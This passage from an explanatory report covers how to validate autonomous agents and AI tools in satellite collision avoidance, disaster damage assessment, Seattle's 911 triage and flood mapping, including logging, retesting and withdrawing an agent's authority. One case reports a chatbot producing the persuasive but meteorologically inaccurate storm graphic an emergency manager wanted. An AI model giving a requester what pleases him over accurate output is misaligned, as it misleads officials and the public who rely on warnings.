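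Some critics object to letting a collision-probability threshold trigger manoeuvres at all. Oktenli (2026) argues in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* that software should not treat the estimated probability as authority to move, because it depends on a model and on the quality of the tracking data. The European Space Agency proposes separating risk assessment, the decision and the authority to act, according to Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026). Operators could approve small, reversible manoeuvres in advance and require more checks for large ones.

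Requiring a person to approve every manoeuvre would be impractical. At five minutes each, approving 1,140 manoeuvres a day would take 95 hours of work. SpaceX could afford the staff, but a satellite with a 30-minute warning does not have time to wait for approval. Approving small manoeuvres in advance avoids this problem, as long as the software does not act on old tracking data and checks whether the other satellite's operator has agreed to move it.

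### Speed and accuracy in disaster response

Emergency services have fewer sensors than satellite operators and often learn late, if at all, that an agent made a mistake. Drone crews at recent disasters have collected up to 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts on the scene could examine. Thomas Manzini, Priyankari Perali and Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University built software that assesses building damage from drone images. The team trained 91 disaster workers before the 2024 hurricane season, and responders used the software after Hurricanes Debby and Helene to assess 415 buildings in about 18 minutes.

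The speed of damage-assessment software is easy to measure during a disaster, but checking its accuracy requires a reliable record of the true damage, which even human assessments may not provide. Manzini, Murphy and colleagues compared labels for 15,814 buildings hit by three earlier hurricanes and found that those based on satellite images disagreed with those based on drone images 29 percent of the time. A service should therefore compare the software's results with later inspections on the ground. It should also record whether anyone used the results to decide where to send crews, since even accurate results don't help if nobody uses them.

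In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, an emergency manager in an Alabama county published a chatbot-generated image showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, an emergency management expert at the University of Alabama, told Grist that the manager wanted local officials to focus on the risk. "It did what he wanted it to do, but it was not meteorologically accurate," she said.

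This was a failure of validation, because the chatbot produced the persuasive picture the manager asked for when the manager needed a forecast. A more capable chatbot might have questioned the request, but a county could prevent the error more reliably by requiring a meteorologist to approve every weather graphic. A meteorologist noticed this error only after the county had published the graphic. The account is second-hand, because the meteorologist told Myers, who told the reporter. An investigator would want the original request and the chatbot's reply, which a manager using a personal account may not have kept.

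People also issue bad warnings without using AI. In 2016, one California county announced a "voluntary" evacuation for a wildfire while a neighbouring county announced a "mandatory" one for the same fire. To find out whether chatbots make its warnings better or worse, a county therefore also has to review the warnings its staff wrote without them.

### Seattle's 911 prompts

Since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has listened to all of Seattle's 911 medical calls and prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reported in June that the fire department had not told callers or held a public review. The software seems to come from the same work as the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen, but a wrong prompt in Seattle could delay an ambulance instead of sending an unnecessary one.

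In 2019 a technology officer in the city government warned the department that using AI on medical calls could treat some groups unfairly, and recommended safeguards that included sharing details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) says the recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere". FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the officer's memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the city to suspend the software until it has completed a public evaluation.

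The department's evidence shows that the software changed what dispatchers did. Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32 percent, less than the 50 percent Corti had announced. The prompts were also meant to make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but they did not. In June the department had no figures on whether callers were better off. Its medical director had nevertheless said in 2025 that the work had validated the system and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls.

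Since 2022 Seattle has exempted ambulances ordered through the nurse line from its time limits and has not tracked how long they take. If the software sent a seriously ill patient to the nurse line and the ambulance took three hours, the city would have no record of the delay. *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the University of Washington is evaluating the program and that the chair of the council's safety committee wants the city to track the waits. The fire department stresses that dispatchers make every decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt.

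A fair evaluation could use the method of the Copenhagen trial, showing the prompts on a random half of suitable calls and following up every caller. Checking for bias would take longer. If 2 percent of transfers were wrong for callers with strong accents and 1 percent for other callers, evaluators would need to follow about 2,300 transferred callers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

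Nobody has shown that the software harmed a caller, but OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, links it to a wrongful-death lawsuit. The lawsuit concerned Pamela Hogan, who waited more than ten hours for an ambulance in 2022 after being transferred to the nurse line. The software's live prompts began more than a year later. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated". Anyone counting incidents from such a database would wrongly attribute her death to the software.

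### Why failure counts are hard to compare

Public records contain detailed accounts of six anomalies on EO-1, one collision involving DART and one bad storm graphic, but these counts cannot show which kind of agent is safest because organisations disclose different amounts. NASA investigates its failures and publishes much of what it finds, but in 2006 it released only a summary on DART, citing export controls. According to NASA Watch, a fuller report later appeared on the website of NASA's engineering safety centre. SpaceX reports its manoeuvres because it made commitments to a regulator, and Seattle's use of AI became widely known because a newspaper asked about it. If a county keeps no logs and no local reporter asks questions, its failures will not appear in the public record.

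Comparing failure rates also requires knowing how many tasks each system performed and using the same definition of a failure. By April 2005 EO-1's agent had taken more than 1,500 images, whereas DART flew once. A repeated command to close a cover counted as an anomaly on EO-1, but a dispatch centre might never log a similar false alarm. The published cases are therefore most useful for finding causes and improving tests.

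### Working through the next failure

Suppose an agent that maps floods marks a dry street as flooded, and a crew loses an hour on a detour. To find out why, the operator needs a record of the agent's inputs and decisions, including the request, the images and their dates, each tool call and its result, and the version of every component. EO-1's engineers could diagnose anomalies because the software stored detailed logs on board and sent them down when needed.

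Engineers can use the logs to classify the cause. The agent may have used a wrong elevation map (a model error), misread a correct one (a software error), or followed an analyst's mistaken request (an operator error). A damaged satellite sensor would be a hardware error. Each type of error needs a different repair, and correcting only the one street would not fix the cause.

Engineers then have to repair the test that missed the error. If the archived floods used the same wrong elevation map, the agent would have passed every replay, just as the July rule passed every test on EO-1's simulator. They should replace the map in the test archive, add the failed case and confirm that the old version of the agent now fails, because a test it still passes cannot detect the error.

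How much to verify again depends on what the repair can affect. A new elevation map for one valley requires new tests there and a short run elsewhere. If the supplier replaces the language model, the service should repeat the whole benchmark and replay stages. It should also repeat them after changing a seemingly small setting that affects how the agent weighs its evidence, as one did in DART.

Performance can also worsen without any change to the software, for example when a new satellite supplies slightly different images. A service can detect this by having analysts check 50 randomly chosen maps a week, and can decide beforehand how many errors would lead it to withdraw the agent's authority. If the agent normally gets 2 percent of maps wrong, a threshold of four errors in a week would raise a false alarm about once a year. If the error rate rose to 10 percent, the weekly check would detect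 it within a week about 75 percent of the time and within two weeks about 94 percent. The agent would then go back to drafting maps for analysts to approve until it had again passed the tests for its former role.
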